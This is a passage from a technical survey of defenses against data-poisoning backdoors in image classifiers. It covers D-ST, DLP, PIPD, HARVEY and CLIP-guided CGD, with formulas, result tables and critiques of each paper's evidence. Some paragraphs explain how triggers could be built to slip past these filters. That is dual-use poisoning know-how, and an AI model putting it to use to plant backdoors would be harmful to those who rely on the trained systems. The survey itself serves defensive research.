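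Several attack success rates are exactly zero, which is lower than ordinary mistakes would produce. This is probably because the unlearning term trains the model to avoid the target label on images where it detects the trigger. The model may still misclassify those images, and the researchers did not report robust accuracy.

Their ablation supports the idea that unlearning provides much of the protection. When they learned the features from all the given labels, including false ones, and kept the second stage unchanged, the five dirty-label attacks still succeeded at most 0.73 percent of the time, but the SIG and label-consistent attacks succeeded 99.77 and 98.34 percent of the time. Learning features without any labels stopped all seven attacks but left clean accuracy between 83 and 86 percent. Using labels carefully in the feature stage therefore improves security mainly against clean-label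 attacks, and otherwise mainly improves accuracy.

D-ST did somewhat worse when fewer images were poisoned. The BadNets attack succeeded 9.44 percent of the time at a poisoning rate of 5 percent, compared with 0.13 percent at a rate of 20 percent. The researchers suspect that clean images ended up in the poisoned group, which at the lower rate is about as large as the number of poisoned images. This can't be the whole explanation, because the SIG attack succeeded just 0.63 percent of the time at the same rate, even though at least 2,250 of the 2,500 images in the poisoned group were clean, since SIG poisoned only about 250.

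The clean group is much more reliable than the poisoned one. With ResNet-50, a larger network, only 9 percent of the images in the poisoned group were poisoned under BadNets. This is no better than random choice, since 9 percent of the whole dataset was poisoned. The clean group was still almost perfectly clean, and the attack succeeded 5.89 percent of the time. As with DBD, a defender can use the ranking to find easy clean images even when it is useless for finding poisoned ones.

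The same paper includes a second method, D-BR, that keeps all the labels. It trains a model normally on the full dataset, which gives the model the backdoor, then alternates between unlearning the poisoned group and relearning the clean group. On the same seven CIFAR-10 attacks, D-BR averaged 92.42 percent clean accuracy and a 0.31 percent attack success rate, slightly better than D-ST on both measures. The two methods used somewhat different versions of the network, so the difference in accuracy means little. Still, the result shows that a defender with a good sample of poisoned images does not need unlabeled training.

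### A poisoned network filters images for a clean one

*The Victim and The Beneficiary* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposed training two networks. The defender lets the "Victim" learn the backdoor, uses it to pick out suspicious images, and keeps only the "Beneficiary" for actual use.

The signal is the entropy of the Victim's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. For class probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$, the entropy is

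$$e = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k .$$

A confident prediction of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has an entropy of 0.11, while (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has an entropy of 1.03. Networks learn triggers early, so after a few epochs a network should already make confident predictions on patched images but not yet on ordinary ones. Unlike the loss, entropy doesn't depend on the given label. A clean truck that the Victim confidently misclassifies as a ship has a high loss but a low entropy, so this filter would treat it as suspicious.

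The Victim trains on the whole dataset for one epoch. The defense then rescales the entropies to run from 0 to 1 and marks every image below a threshold as suspicious. From then on, the Victim trains only on suspicious images, with their given labels. This strengthens the backdoor and slows the learning of ordinary images, which widens the gap between poisoned and ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the threshold falls from 1 to 0.2 over three epochs and then stays there. Unlike DBD, ASD and D-ST, this defense does not fix the sizes of the two pools in advance.

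The supplement to *The Victim and The Beneficiary* describes how the threshold of 0.2 was chosen. The researchers fitted two bell curves to the entropies, much as DivideMix does with losses, and trained the Victim until the curves had roughly separated. They chose the thresholds using BadNets and Blended, then kept them for the other attacks. An automatic version refits the curves for each dataset, so it needs no known attack for tuning. On CIFAR-10 it kept attack success at or below 2.51 percent, but clean accuracy under WaNet fell from 94.15 to 91.74 percent.

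### AttentionMix damages the triggers that the filter misses

The entropy filter is not good enough alone, because the poisoned images that the Victim misses are enough to plant a backdoor in a network trained on the rest. Zhu and colleagues trained a network on only the images that passed the filter, at a poisoning rate of 10 percent. The Blended attack still succeeded 76.70 percent of the time, and WaNet and the input-aware attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

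For this reason the Beneficiary trains on blended images. MixUp, which MixMatch uses, blends two images evenly across their whole area. AttentionMix blends only the region that most affects the network's features, because in a poisoned image that region is likely to contain the trigger.

To find the region, AttentionMix squares the network's final feature maps and adds them up, which gives a value for each location. It enlarges this attention map to the size of the picture and rescales it to run from 0 to 1. The mask $M$ is 1 wherever the value is at least 0.1 and 0 elsewhere. For an image $x_1$ and a partner $x_2$, the blend is

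$$\tilde{x} = (1-M)\odot x_1 + M \odot (a\,x_1 + b\,x_2), \qquad a = \frac{w_1}{w_1+w_2}, \quad b = \frac{w_2}{w_1+w_2},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ express how important the region is to each picture. The new label is

$$\tilde{y} = (1-w_1)\,y_1 + w_1\,(a\,y_1 + b\,y_2).$$

Suppose the region has an importance of 0.87 in a picture of a cat and 0.71 in a picture of a dog. Then $a$ is about 0.55 and $b$ about 0.45, and the label becomes 0.61 cat and 0.39 dog. If the same region covered only background in the dog picture, $w_2$ would be small and the cat picture would remain almost unchanged.

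Some earlier techniques paste a region of one image into another. Pasting can carry a complete trigger into a clean image, whereas blending, as in AttentionMix, leaves the trigger faded and mixed with other content. When Zhu and colleagues replaced AttentionMix with Attentive CutMix, which pastes the most important region, the Blended attack succeeded 4.62 percent of the time instead of 0.63 percent.

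They also report a large advantage against WaNet and the input-aware attack, but part of that evidence is doubtful. For each of the three alternatives to AttentionMix, their table lists the same clean accuracy under both attacks, and for two of them the attack success rates also match. Two different attacks are very unlikely to produce identical results like these, so the researchers may have copied one column from the other by mistake.

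### The Victim weakens false pseudo-labels

The Beneficiary trains on the filtered images for 100 epochs, with a new selection every five epochs. For the next 100 epochs, it also trains on the suspicious images, without their given labels. It averages its predictions over several altered copies of each suspicious image and uses the most likely class as the pseudo-label.

If the Beneficiary still has traces of the backdoor, it may label a patched truck "cat". The defense therefore subtracts the Victim's prediction $F_v(x)$, expressed as class probabilities, from the pseudo-label $\hat y$:

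$$y' = \text{clip}(\hat y - F_v(x),\, 0,\, 1).$$

The clipping replaces negative values with 0. If the Victim gives "cat" a probability of 0.95, the weight of the false label "cat" drops from 1 to 0.05, so the image does little to train the Beneficiary to predict "cat". If the Beneficiary has correctly guessed "truck" and the Victim gives that class 0.02, the label keeps a weight of 0.98. Most clean images should also keep most of their weight, because the Victim is bad at recognizing ordinary objects. The defense also applies this suppression to the labels of the images that passed the filter.

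The ablation table shows what each part adds, measured by the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 in percent. The label-consistent attack is the weaker version, which changes pixels by at most 16 levels.

| Version | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Input-aware | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100 | 99.76 | 95.84 | 95.18 | 96.93 |
| Filter only | 10.01 | 76.70 | 90.97 | 93.04 | 2.70 |
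| With AttentionMix | 0.42 | 1.42 | 25.16 | 50.01 | 2.09 |
| With unlabeled suspicious images | 1.21 | 1.52 | 1.23 | 28.79 | 3.29 |
| With suppressed pseudo-labels | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 1.43 | 1.06 |
| Full defense | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 1.13 | 1.01 |

Huang and colleagues' ablation of DBD could not separate the benefit of keeping the suspicious images from that of fine-tuning the network. Zhu and colleagues' ablation comes much closer to doing so. Adding the suspicious images without their labels raised clean accuracy by 1.2 to 1.8 points and cut WaNet's success rate from 25.16 to 1.23 percent. The success rates of BadNets, Blended and the label-consistent attack rose slightly, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to poisoned images that the Beneficiary labeled as the target class. Unlabeled training was not enough against the input-aware attack without the Victim's corrections.

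This last stage has an even larger effect in the supplement's results. In the full runs, WaNet still succeeded 75.33 percent of the time after the first 100 epochs and the input-aware attack 76.34 percent, and both ended near 1 percent. The rates after 100 epochs are much higher than the 25.16 and 50.01 percent in the ablation, perhaps because the ablation trained its networks for longer. The filter and AttentionMix failed to stop the two attacks in both the full runs and the ablation.

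The full defense kept the success rate of every attack on CIFAR-10 at or below 1.13 percent, including SIG and the stronger label-consistent attack. Clean accuracy was between 93.9 and 94.4 percent, at most 1.05 points below the undefended models. On a 12-class subset of ImageNet, the highest attack success rate was 1.92 percent, for WaNet. These WaNet results are more informative than Huang and colleagues' because Zhu and colleagues kept the noise mode that the DBD experiments had dropped.

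The defense also worked against most attacks at poisoning rates of up to 50 percent, although clean accuracy fell at the highest rate. High rates help the filter because the Victim learns the trigger more easily from more poisoned images. Zhu and colleagues did not test rates below 10 percent, where the Victim would have fewer poisoned images to learn from.

### DLP removes the backdoor before it guesses labels

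*DLP* (Ying and Wu, 2024), which first appeared in a journal in 2023, also uses entropy but keeps far fewer labels. The defense, named for its decoupled learning process, trains a single network in three steps.

DLP begins with 10 epochs of ordinary training on the poisoned data, which is enough for the network to learn the backdoor but not the ordinary task. It then ranks the images by entropy and treats the 1 percent with the lowest entropy as poisoned and the 1 percent with the highest, drawn from every class, as clean. On CIFAR-10 each group has about 500 images.

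The clean group therefore consists of the images that are hardest for the network, whereas DBD selects the easiest. Choosing hard images is safe if the trigger is the only source of false labels. If the dataset also has ordinary labeling errors, the mislabeled images would probably have high entropy too, and some of them would enter the clean group.

Next, DLP trains for 20 epochs to increase the loss on the 500 images it considers poisoned. Finally, it removes the labels from all images outside the clean group and trains on the full dataset with FixMatch. About 99 percent of the images are unlabeled in this last step, including any poisoned ones the filter missed.

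The table shows clean accuracy and attack success rate after each step on CIFAR-10, in percent. The poisoning rate was 10 percent.

| Attack | Clean accuracy after ordinary training | Clean accuracy after unlearning | Clean accuracy after FixMatch | ASR after ordinary training | ASR after unlearning | ASR after FixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 75.54 | 61.16 | 93.08 | 99.96 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
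| Trojan | 77.87 | 65.11 | 92.19 | 99.78 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Blended | 71.81 | 45.93 | 91.93 | 99.99 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Label-consistent | 74.36 | 70.99 | 92.04 | 99.86 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| SIG | 69.04 | 52.04 | 92.98 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Unlearning removes the backdoor but damages the classifier, especially under the Blended attack, which mixes the trigger into the whole image. FixMatch repairs the damage without restoring the backdoor. On an ImageNet subset, the final attack success rates were at most 0.27 percent and clean accuracy was about 93 percent.

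Ying and Wu give two reasons why the backdoor does not return. FixMatch alters the unlabeled images heavily, which destroys the trigger, and the poisoned images no longer have labels that connect the trigger to the target class. These reasons are insufficient, because the attack success rate hardly fell in their own test when they skipped the unlearning step. A network that already has the backdoor guesses the false labels again, so removing those labels is safe only after most of the backdoor is gone.

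Group size also matters. With groups of 0.1 percent, or 50 images on CIFAR-10, BadNets succeeded 34.26 percent of the time. Groups of 5 or 10 percent worked about as well as 1 percent. With 1 percent groups, raising the poisoning rate from 10 to 50 percent increased the attack success rate from 0.24 to 3.68 percent. Ying and Wu, like Zhu and colleagues, tested no poisoning rate below 10 percent. They also didn't test WaNet or the input-aware attack, the two attacks that succeeded most often against Zhu and colleagues' entropy filter.

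### PIPD never uses the suspicious images as unlabeled data

Chen, Wu and Zhou (2024), in *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-Time Backdoor Defense*, tried to sort the images so accurately that there would be little left to recover. Their method, PIPD, starts with ABL's modified loss and takes the 1 percent of images with the lowest loss as a poisoned sample $P_p$ and the 20 percent with the highest as a clean sample $P_b$. It then looks for channels, the separate feature maps within a layer, that respond unusually strongly to the poisoned sample. For channel $i$ in layer $l$, with response $f_i^l$, it computes

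$$d_i^l = \max_{x \in P_p} f_i^l(x) - (\mu_{b,i}^l + 3\sigma_{b,i}^l),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the response over the clean sample. PIPD adds up each image's responses in the channels with the largest $d$ and divides the dataset into two clusters by this total. It adds the newly identified clean images to the clean sample and repeats the process eight times. The repetition is essential. After one round, BadNets still succeeded 99.81 percent of the time, compared with 0.52 percent after five.

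The final model trains on the clean cluster as usual. For images in the poisoned cluster, PIPD increases the loss on the given label, but only while the model still predicts that label. PIPD never assigns these images new labels, so it is not a semi-supervised defense.

At a poisoning rate of 5 percent for dirty-label attacks, PIPD averaged 94.50 percent clean accuracy and a 0.43 percent attack success rate across nine attacks on CIFAR-10. A separate test of the sorting used seven attacks and left out WaNet, which was among the nine. In that test, PIPD found 99.95 percent of the poisoned images and wrongly isolated 0.06 percent of the clean ones, or about 30 out of 47,500. Training on those images without labels could hardly have improved accuracy. Keeping suspicious images is most valuable when the sorting is poor, as with Zhu and colleagues' filter.

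### What each signal assumes about the trigger

D-ST relies on the trigger failing when the image is rotated or shifted, but an attacker can train the trigger to survive such changes. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) did this with random flips and shrinking. Its attacks, BadNets+ and Blended Attack+, kept a high success rate when a defender flipped or shrank the test images. BadNets+ also worked on printed pictures photographed from different distances, where plain BadNets failed. Neither paper tests BadNets+ against D-ST, and the attacker would probably have to add rotations and larger shifts to the training. Because such a trigger takes more varied forms, it may also need more poisoned images. Even without this kind of trigger, D-ST did not resist every attack that Zhao and Wressnegger later tried.

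The Victim's filter and DLP depend on the network becoming confident about triggered images before ordinary ones. WaNet, the input-aware attack and Blended all break this assumption often enough to plant a backdoor, as the filter-only results show. In 2026 work on coreset selection, Zhao and Wressnegger found that entropy from a single epoch is an unstable indicator, and that the gap between poisoned and clean images shrinks toward the end of training. Summing entropy over many epochs was more reliable but still did not fully separate WaNet's poisoned images from clean ones. DLP reduces the problem by measuring after only 10 epochs, and Zhu and colleagues reduce it by withholding most clean images from the Victim.

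DLP also assumes that all the poisoned images share one target label. Ying and Wu concede that it can hardly stop attacks with several targets, because the difference in learning speed then disappears. The BadNets variant that relabels each class as the next is one such attack, and D-ST limited it to 2.05 percent.

PIPD works only if the trigger produces unusually strong responses in some channels. Adversarial Embedding, an attack from 2020, trains the network so that triggered and clean images have similar internal features, which would remove the difference PIPD relies on. The attacker must control the training to do this. Chen, Wu and Zhou state that PIPD cannot counter attackers who control the whole training process and adjust the poisoned images as it runs. An attacker who can only supply a dataset would have to achieve the same effect through the images alone.

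## Splitting the data without trusted images, 2025 and 2026

ASD needs ten clean images per class, and somebody has to check them. DBD needs no clean images, but it takes far longer to train because it first learns features without labels. Several defenses from 2025 and 2026 are designed to avoid both the manual checking and the long training. Because they have no clean images to start from, each relies on some other assumption about the attack or the data.

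### BSD narrows the search to the target label

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bi-perspective Splitting Defense* that defenders have underused clean hard images and the attacker's target label, which is easier to find than the poisoned images. Their method, BSD, uses both and needs no clean seed images.

Knowing the target label helps a defender because a dirty-label attack with one target puts all its false labels in one class. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, about 7,500 images carry the label "cat", and the 42,500 images labeled as the other nine classes are all clean. A defender who knows that the target is "cat" can trust those 42,500 images and only has to separate 5,000 real cats from 2,500 pictures of other things. On a balanced dataset like CIFAR-10, the defender can find the target by counting labels. Counting works less well on a dataset like GTSRB, where some signs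 are much more common than others.

BSD splits the data in two ways. The first uses open-set recognition, in which a classifier must recognize the classes it knows and detect images that belong to none of them. This suits the target class, where a patched truck labeled "cat" does not look like the actual cats. The second uses loss statistics from an auxiliary network that Shen and colleagues call the "altruistic" model. The lay summary of *Bi-perspective Splitting Defense* describes the two perspectives as how the AI understands each example and how difficult the example is to learn.

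The two signals should fail on different images. A patched bird correctly labeled "bird" looks like the other birds, so its content isn't suspicious, but the network may learn it unusually fast. A truck seen from an odd angle may have a high loss even though it looks more like a truck than anything else.

BSD therefore relies on the defender to identify the target label instead of using clean seeds. If the defender wrongly took the target to be "ship" and trusted every other label, all 2,500 images falsely labeled "cat" would keep that label. BSD has some protection against this mistake because it also splits the data by loss. An attack that relabels every class as the next one is harder to handle because it leaves no class free of false labels.

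Shen and colleagues report that BSD beats existing defenses by more than 20 percent in average defense effectiveness rating. The rating counts only half of any change in attack success. If the gain means 0.20 on the rating's scale and clean accuracy is similar, the average attack success rate is about 40 percentage points lower with BSD. Another defense would fall that far behind if it matched BSD against 60 percent of the attacks and failed completely against the rest. The figure is good evidence that BSD fails less often than the other defenses, but weak evidence of how well it does against any one attack.

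### HARVEY trains a network to recognize poison

Zhao and Wressnegger presented HARVEY in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*. It looks for poisoned images and treats the rest as clean, whereas DBD and ASD look for clean images and treat the rest as suspicious.

The method begins by training a network for 20 epochs on the whole dataset with the given labels. Networks usually learn poisoned images first, so the half of the dataset with the lowest loss should contain most of the poison. If 5,000 of 50,000 images are poisoned and all of them fall in that half, they make up 20 percent of it, compared with 10 percent of the whole dataset.

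HARVEY then discards this network and trains a new one, the reference model, over 20 rounds. In each round, the reference model trains for ten epochs on the images that currently look most like poison. It uses ABL's modified loss, but with the cutoff lowered from 0.5 to 0.01, which limits how closely the model can fit the clean images still in the group. For one more epoch, HARVEY makes the model unlearn the images that it currently considers clean. If $D_{\text{clean}}$ is that group and $\ell_{\text{CE}}$ the cross-entropy, the unlearning loss is

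$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = -\lambda \sum_{(x,y) \in D_{\text{clean}}} \mathbb{1}[f(x) = y]\; \ell_{\text{CE}}(f(x), y), \qquad \lambda = 0.01 .$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ restricts HARVEY's sum to images that the model still classifies according to their labels, so an image drops out of the sum once the model predicts a different label.

At the end of the round, HARVEY computes the reverse cross-entropy of every image in the dataset and treats those below half the maximum as poisoned. It trains the next round on the half of this group with the lowest loss, adding a few images where needed to keep each class at 1 percent or more of its original size.

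After 20 rounds, the reference model has a strong backdoor and little ability to recognize ordinary objects. It has trained mostly on images with the target label, so it also gives that label to clean images of the target class. If the target is "airplane", most clean airplanes end up among the suspected poison. HARVEY recovers many of them with the reference model from the first round, which still distinguishes ordinary airplanes from patched trucks. It returns suspected images with a high loss under this earlier model to the clean group. When Zhao and Wressnegger used the model from the ninth round instead, clean accuracy fell.

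Finally, HARVEY trains a new classifier on the clean group for 100 epochs, using the group's labels and ordinary cross-entropy. It leaves out the suspected images, so it is a deletion defense rather than a semi-supervised one.

### The threshold is a probability of one half

Zhao and Wressnegger credit much of HARVEY's accuracy to reverse cross-entropy. Its value is $C(1-p_y)$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the image's label. Setting the threshold at half the maximum gives

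$$C(1 - p_y) < \frac{C}{2} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p_y > \frac{1}{2}.$$

The constant $C$ cancels, so HARVEY counts an image as poisoned if the backdoored model assigns its label a probability above one half. Ordinary cross-entropy with a threshold of $\log 2$, about 0.69, would produce the same split.

The paper's comparison of reverse cross-entropy with ordinary cross-entropy is not fair. Zhao and Wressnegger set the threshold for ordinary cross-entropy at 5.0, which isolated every image whose label the model gave a probability above about 0.7 percent. This removed too many clean images, and accuracy fell by 3.5 to 9.5 points across four attacks. The test shows that a badly placed threshold is harmful. Reverse cross-entropy does make it easier to choose a good threshold, because its range is fixed in advance.

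### Why poison might be easier to collect

In DBD, poisoned images that slip into the trusted pool can bring in more at the next ranking. In HARVEY, the same feedback helps the defender. Each poisoned image in the training group strengthens the backdoor, which makes the remaining ones easier to find. Clean images that enter the group by mistake do less harm because they share no single feature.

The reference model also has less to learn, because it only has to learn the trigger to recognize poison. A network that recognizes clean images has to learn what trucks, cats and eight other classes look like, and hard clean images are still difficult to tell from poison. Zhao and Wressnegger therefore expected HARVEY to work even with a small network. They tested it on WRN16-1, which is about 90 percent accurate on CIFAR-10 without a defense, and no attack succeeded more than 1.83 percent of the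 time.

This need not contradict the results for DBD, whose ranking was much better at finding clean images than at finding poison, because the two methods rank images with very different networks and can tolerate different mistakes. DBD only has to find 25,000 easy clean images and can treat the rest as unlabeled. HARVEY keeps the label of every image it does not isolate, so it has to catch nearly all of the poison, but it can tolerate losing some clean images.

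HARVEY isolates many clean images by mistake, but this is harmless. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and 10 percent BadNets poisoning, it isolated all 5,000 poisoned images and about 4,000 clean ones. Across six attacks, between 25 and 44 percent of the isolated images were clean. HARVEY missed more than a handful of poisoned images only with WaNet, where it missed about 73. These were not enough to create a working backdoor, perhaps because Zhao and Wressnegger kept WaNet's noise mode, which adds warped images with correct labels.

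HARVEY replaces clean seeds with the assumption that a network learns the trigger faster than anything else in the data. If an attacker's trigger were slow to learn, much of the poison could start in the supposedly clean half, and HARVEY would train its reference model to forget the backdoor it is supposed to detect. The assumption is also weaker when poison is rarer, because networks then learn it more slowly.

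### HARVEY's results and the value of the deleted images

The table shows HARVEY's results in percent. The poisoning rate was 10 percent except for the label-consistent attack, which altered half of the target class's images on CIFAR-10 and all of them on Tiny ImageNet.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy, no defense | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy, HARVEY | CIFAR-10, ASR | Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy, no defense | Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy, HARVEY | Tiny ImageNet, ASR |
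|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.80 | 93.34 | 0.56 | 57.03 | 57.83 | 0.00 |
| Trojan | 93.58 | 93.96 | 0.93 | 56.65 | 57.27 | 0.06 |
| Blended | 94.01 | 93.37 | 0.58 | 56.86 | 56.48 | 0.07 |
| WaNet | 93.36 | 93.56 | 1.22 | 56.68 | 56.31 | 0.48 |
| Input-aware | 93.62 | 93.11 | 0.77 | 57.21 | 57.24 | 0.02 |
| Label-consistent | 94.25 | 93.52 | 0.49 | 57.43 | 57.37 | 0.00 |

On CIFAR-10, average accuracy fell by about 0.3 points. On GTSRB, the highest attack success rate was 0.87 percent. Across three other network architectures on CIFAR-10, the highest rate was 2.15 percent, for WaNet on VGG-11. Accuracy in that case also dropped, from 88.95 to 86.42 percent. HARVEY worked no matter which of the ten CIFAR-10 classes the attack targeted.

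HARVEY's result against the label-consistent attack on Tiny ImageNet is less reassuring than it looks in the table. The attack altered all 500 training images in the target class, and HARVEY isolated 99 percent of them. The final classifier therefore had only about five images to learn that class from, and it probably almost never predicts it, with or without a trigger. Average accuracy hardly changed because the class makes up only 0.5 percent of the test set.

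Zhao and Wressnegger also tested a version of HARVEY that keeps the isolated images but drops their labels. They trained the final classifier with MixMatch, using the clean group as labeled data and the suspected poison as unlabeled data. The table gives percentages for both versions on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Clean accuracy, images deleted | Clean accuracy, images kept without labels | ASR, images deleted | ASR, images kept without labels |
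|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.34 | 92.36 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Blended | 93.37 | 94.12 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Input-aware | 93.11 | 92.87 | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| WaNet | 93.56 | 92.44 | 1.22 | 0.48 |

Keeping the suspicious images as unlabeled data lowered attack success in all four cases, but the rates were already so low that this matters little. Accuracy rose under the Blended attack and fell under the other three. The semi-supervised version took six times as long, so Zhao and Wressnegger chose deletion. When sorting leaves more than 40,000 images with almost entirely correct labels, a few thousand unlabeled ones can't add much. Unlabeled images were far more useful in *The Victim and The Beneficiary*, where the filter missed enough poisoned images to plant a backdoor.

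HARVEY also takes little computing time. On CIFAR-10, it took 0.95 hours on one graphics card, compared with 0.52 hours for ordinary training. A little over half of the 0.95 hours went into sorting the data.

A defender usually does not know whether a dataset is poisoned. HARVEY always isolates something, so on a clean dataset it throws away good images. This lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on Tiny ImageNet with the larger networks, and by at most 1.3 points in the other tests. At a poisoning rate of 20 percent, accuracy fell to between 89.6 and 92.1 percent, but the attacks still failed.

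These results depend on the unlearning step. Without it, clean accuracy fell to about 81 percent under WaNet and the input-aware attack, which succeeded 8.14 and 7.16 percent of the time. Zhao and Wressnegger set $\lambda$, the strength of unlearning, to 0.01, and values of 0.015 or more either lowered accuracy or spoiled the split. The cutoff in the modified loss was also 0.01, and raising it to 0.02 began to cause errors with the input-aware attack. These margins are narrow for a defender, who cannot check the settings on a new dataset without knowing which images are poisoned.

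### CLIP checks the labels from outside

A defender can also use a model that never trained on the poisoned data. In *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, Xu, Yang and colleagues present CGD, a defense that uses CLIP, a public model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP can estimate which class name best fits a picture without training on the defender's dataset, and CGD uses these estimates to check the labels.

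CGD scores each image twice, using the cross-entropy loss on its given label, $-\log p(y \mid x)$. One score comes from CLIP and the other from a suspicious model trained normally on the poisoned data for five epochs. Xu and colleagues call these entropy scores, but they depend on the label, unlike the entropy in *The Victim and The Beneficiary*.

A high CLIP score means the label does not fit the picture, as with a patched truck labeled "cat". The score also exposes clean-image attacks, where only the labels are false. It cannot expose a clean-label attack, because a patched bird labeled "bird" has the right label. The other score can help there, because the suspicious model quickly learns to rely on the patch, which makes its loss on the patched bird unusually low.

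CGD converts both scores to ranks between 0 and 1, written $r_{\text{CLIP}}$ and $r_{\text{model}}$, and applies two thresholds with $0 < \sigma_2 \le \sigma_1 < 1/2$:

$$\text{clean:}\quad r_{\text{CLIP}} \le 1-\sigma_1 \ \text{ and } \ r_{\text{model}} \ge \sigma_1,$$

$$\text{triggered:}\quad r_{\text{CLIP}} > 1-\sigma_2 \ \text{ or } \ r_{\text{model}} < \sigma_2 .$$

Some made-up ranks show how this works with $\sigma_1 = 0.3$ and $\sigma_2 = 0.1$:

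| Image and given label | CLIP rank | Model rank | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truck, "truck" | 0.30 | 0.50 | Clean |
| Patched truck, "cat" | 0.99 | 0.05 | Triggered |
| Patched bird, "bird" | 0.40 | 0.02 | Triggered |
| Odd-angle truck, "truck" | 0.80 | 0.90 | Neither |

CGD does not train on images that fall in neither group. Because it uses ranks, the triggered group would contain between 10 and 20 percent of the dataset with these thresholds, however much poison there is. At a poisoning rate of 5 percent, at least half of the group would be clean.

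### What CGD does with each group

CGD does not train a new classifier. It fine-tunes the suspicious model, which already has the backdoor, with three losses at once. On the clean group it uses ordinary cross-entropy. On the triggered group it lowers the probability of the given label and also trains the model to match CLIP's predicted probabilities $q$. If $p$ stands for the model's own probabilities, the loss for one image in the triggered group is approximately

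$$\lambda_{\text{un}} \log p_y + \lambda_{\text{distill}}\, \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p),$$

where KL measures how far $p$ is from $q$. CGD thus keeps the suspicious pictures and replaces their labels with guesses, as semi-supervised defenses do, but the guesses come from CLIP. The model being repaired therefore cannot reinforce its own backdoor by guessing "cat" for a patched truck.

Unlearning the given label would be dangerous on its own, because so many images in the triggered group are clean. CLIP's predictions limit the damage. As long as $\lambda_{\text{distill}}\, q_y$ is larger than $\lambda_{\text{un}}$, the loss is lowest at

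$$p_y = \frac{\lambda_{\text{distill}}\, q_y - \lambda_{\text{un}}}{\lambda_{\text{distill}} - \lambda_{\text{un}}} .$$

With weights of 1 for distillation and 0.1 for unlearning, if CLIP gives a clean truck's label a probability of 0.90, the model learns to give it 0.89, which does almost no harm. If CLIP gives "cat" a probability of 0.02 for the patched truck, the condition fails and training pushes the model's probability for "cat" toward zero. The same would happen to a correct label that CLIP rates below 0.1, so the model can still learn something false from images that CLIP classifies poorly.

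The next table gives CGD's results on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5 percent. All values are percentages. BPP and SSBA are two more attacks with false labels, CTRL is another clean-label attack, and FLIP and GCB are clean-image attacks.

| Attack | Clean accuracy, no defense | Clean accuracy, CGD | ASR, CGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.8 | 92.8 | 0.0 |
| Blended | 93.7 | 93.2 | 0.0 |
| WaNet | 90.6 | 94.0 | 0.3 |
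| BPP | 91.4 | 94.0 | 0.3 |
| Input-aware | 89.7 | 93.3 | 0.7 |
| SSBA | 93.0 | 92.9 | 0.0 |
| CTRL | 93.6 | 93.6 | 0.1 |
| SIG | 93.6 | 93.3 | 0.0 |
| Label-consistent | 93.4 | 93.2 | 0.0 |
| FLIP | 89.9 | 92.5 | 0.5 |
| GCB | 88.6 | 92.3 | 0.0 |

Every attack succeeded less than 1 percent of the time, including the clean-label attacks, where removing labels offers the least protection. The average attack success rate was 0.6 percent on CIFAR-100, 1.0 percent on GTSRB and 0.1 percent on Tiny ImageNet. According to the paper's summary, clean accuracy fell by at most 0.3 points, but it fell by 0.5 points under the Blended attack.

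Average clean accuracy rose by 1.5 points. Part of this gain comes from undoing the damage that false labels in a clean-image attack do to accuracy on ordinary pictures. The rest may come from the extra training and from CLIP, which was trained on hundreds of millions of pictures that defenses like DBD and HARVEY never use. CGD runs in under three minutes, but the defender must first train the suspicious model in the usual way.

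CGD doesn't need clean seeds, but it assumes that a public model can recognize the defender's classes. This assumption is easy to satisfy for cats and trucks and much harder for bird species or tumors. Xu and colleagues tested it using a CLIP model with only 7.5 percent accuracy. Attack success was still only 0.7 percent, and clean accuracy fell by 0.7 points. The split depends on ranking false labels below true ones, which a model can do even if it misclassifies most images. The suspicious model's own score may also have identified much of the poison without CLIP.

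The public model might itself have a backdoor. Xu and colleagues also tested CGD with a backdoored CLIP model, and CGD removed the classifier's backdoor without passing on CLIP's. This is plausible when the two triggers differ, because few if any of the defender's pictures would then contain CLIP's trigger.

CGD's clean group can also supply the set of clean images, typically 5 percent of the training data, that many older repair methods need. When Xu and colleagues used it this way, the results were sometimes better than with images known to be clean. A defender could presumably fill ASD's seed set from the clean group too, although ASD tolerated only three poisoned images among its 100 seeds.

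### Other substitutes for clean images

In *Backdoor Defense via Enhanced Splitting and Trap Isolation*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) add an extra "trap" class to the classifier and move the images they identify as poisoned into it, instead of treating them as unlabeled. After training, an image with the trigger should be classified as "trap" instead of the attacker's target class. They report success on three datasets and five network architectures. The trap class gives the user a warning that a semi-supervised defense does not, but the classifier still fails to recognize the patched truck as a truck. If the split wrongly isolates clean images, the classifier would also learn to put similar images in the trap class.

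*Mellivora Capensis* (2024) relies on the observation that poisoned images are more robust to perturbation than clean ones, instead of relying on clean data. D-ST assumes nearly the reverse, that the features of poisoned images change more when the image is rotated and shifted. Both can be true if the perturbations differ. A rotation can stop the network from recognizing the attacker's patch, while a perturbation that leaves the patch intact may make a truck hard to recognize without changing the network's prediction of the attacker's label. A defender who uses either signal therefore has to choose the perturbation carefully.

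Zhao and Wressnegger returned to the search for clean images in their 2026 work on coresets, small subsets informative enough to train on. Their method, ABCS, selects a coreset without any clean reference images. They grant that such images make splitting more reliable, but argue that a fixed reference set becomes less useful as the network changes during training. ASD partly addresses this because it uses its seed images mainly at the start.

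### Pools of time series

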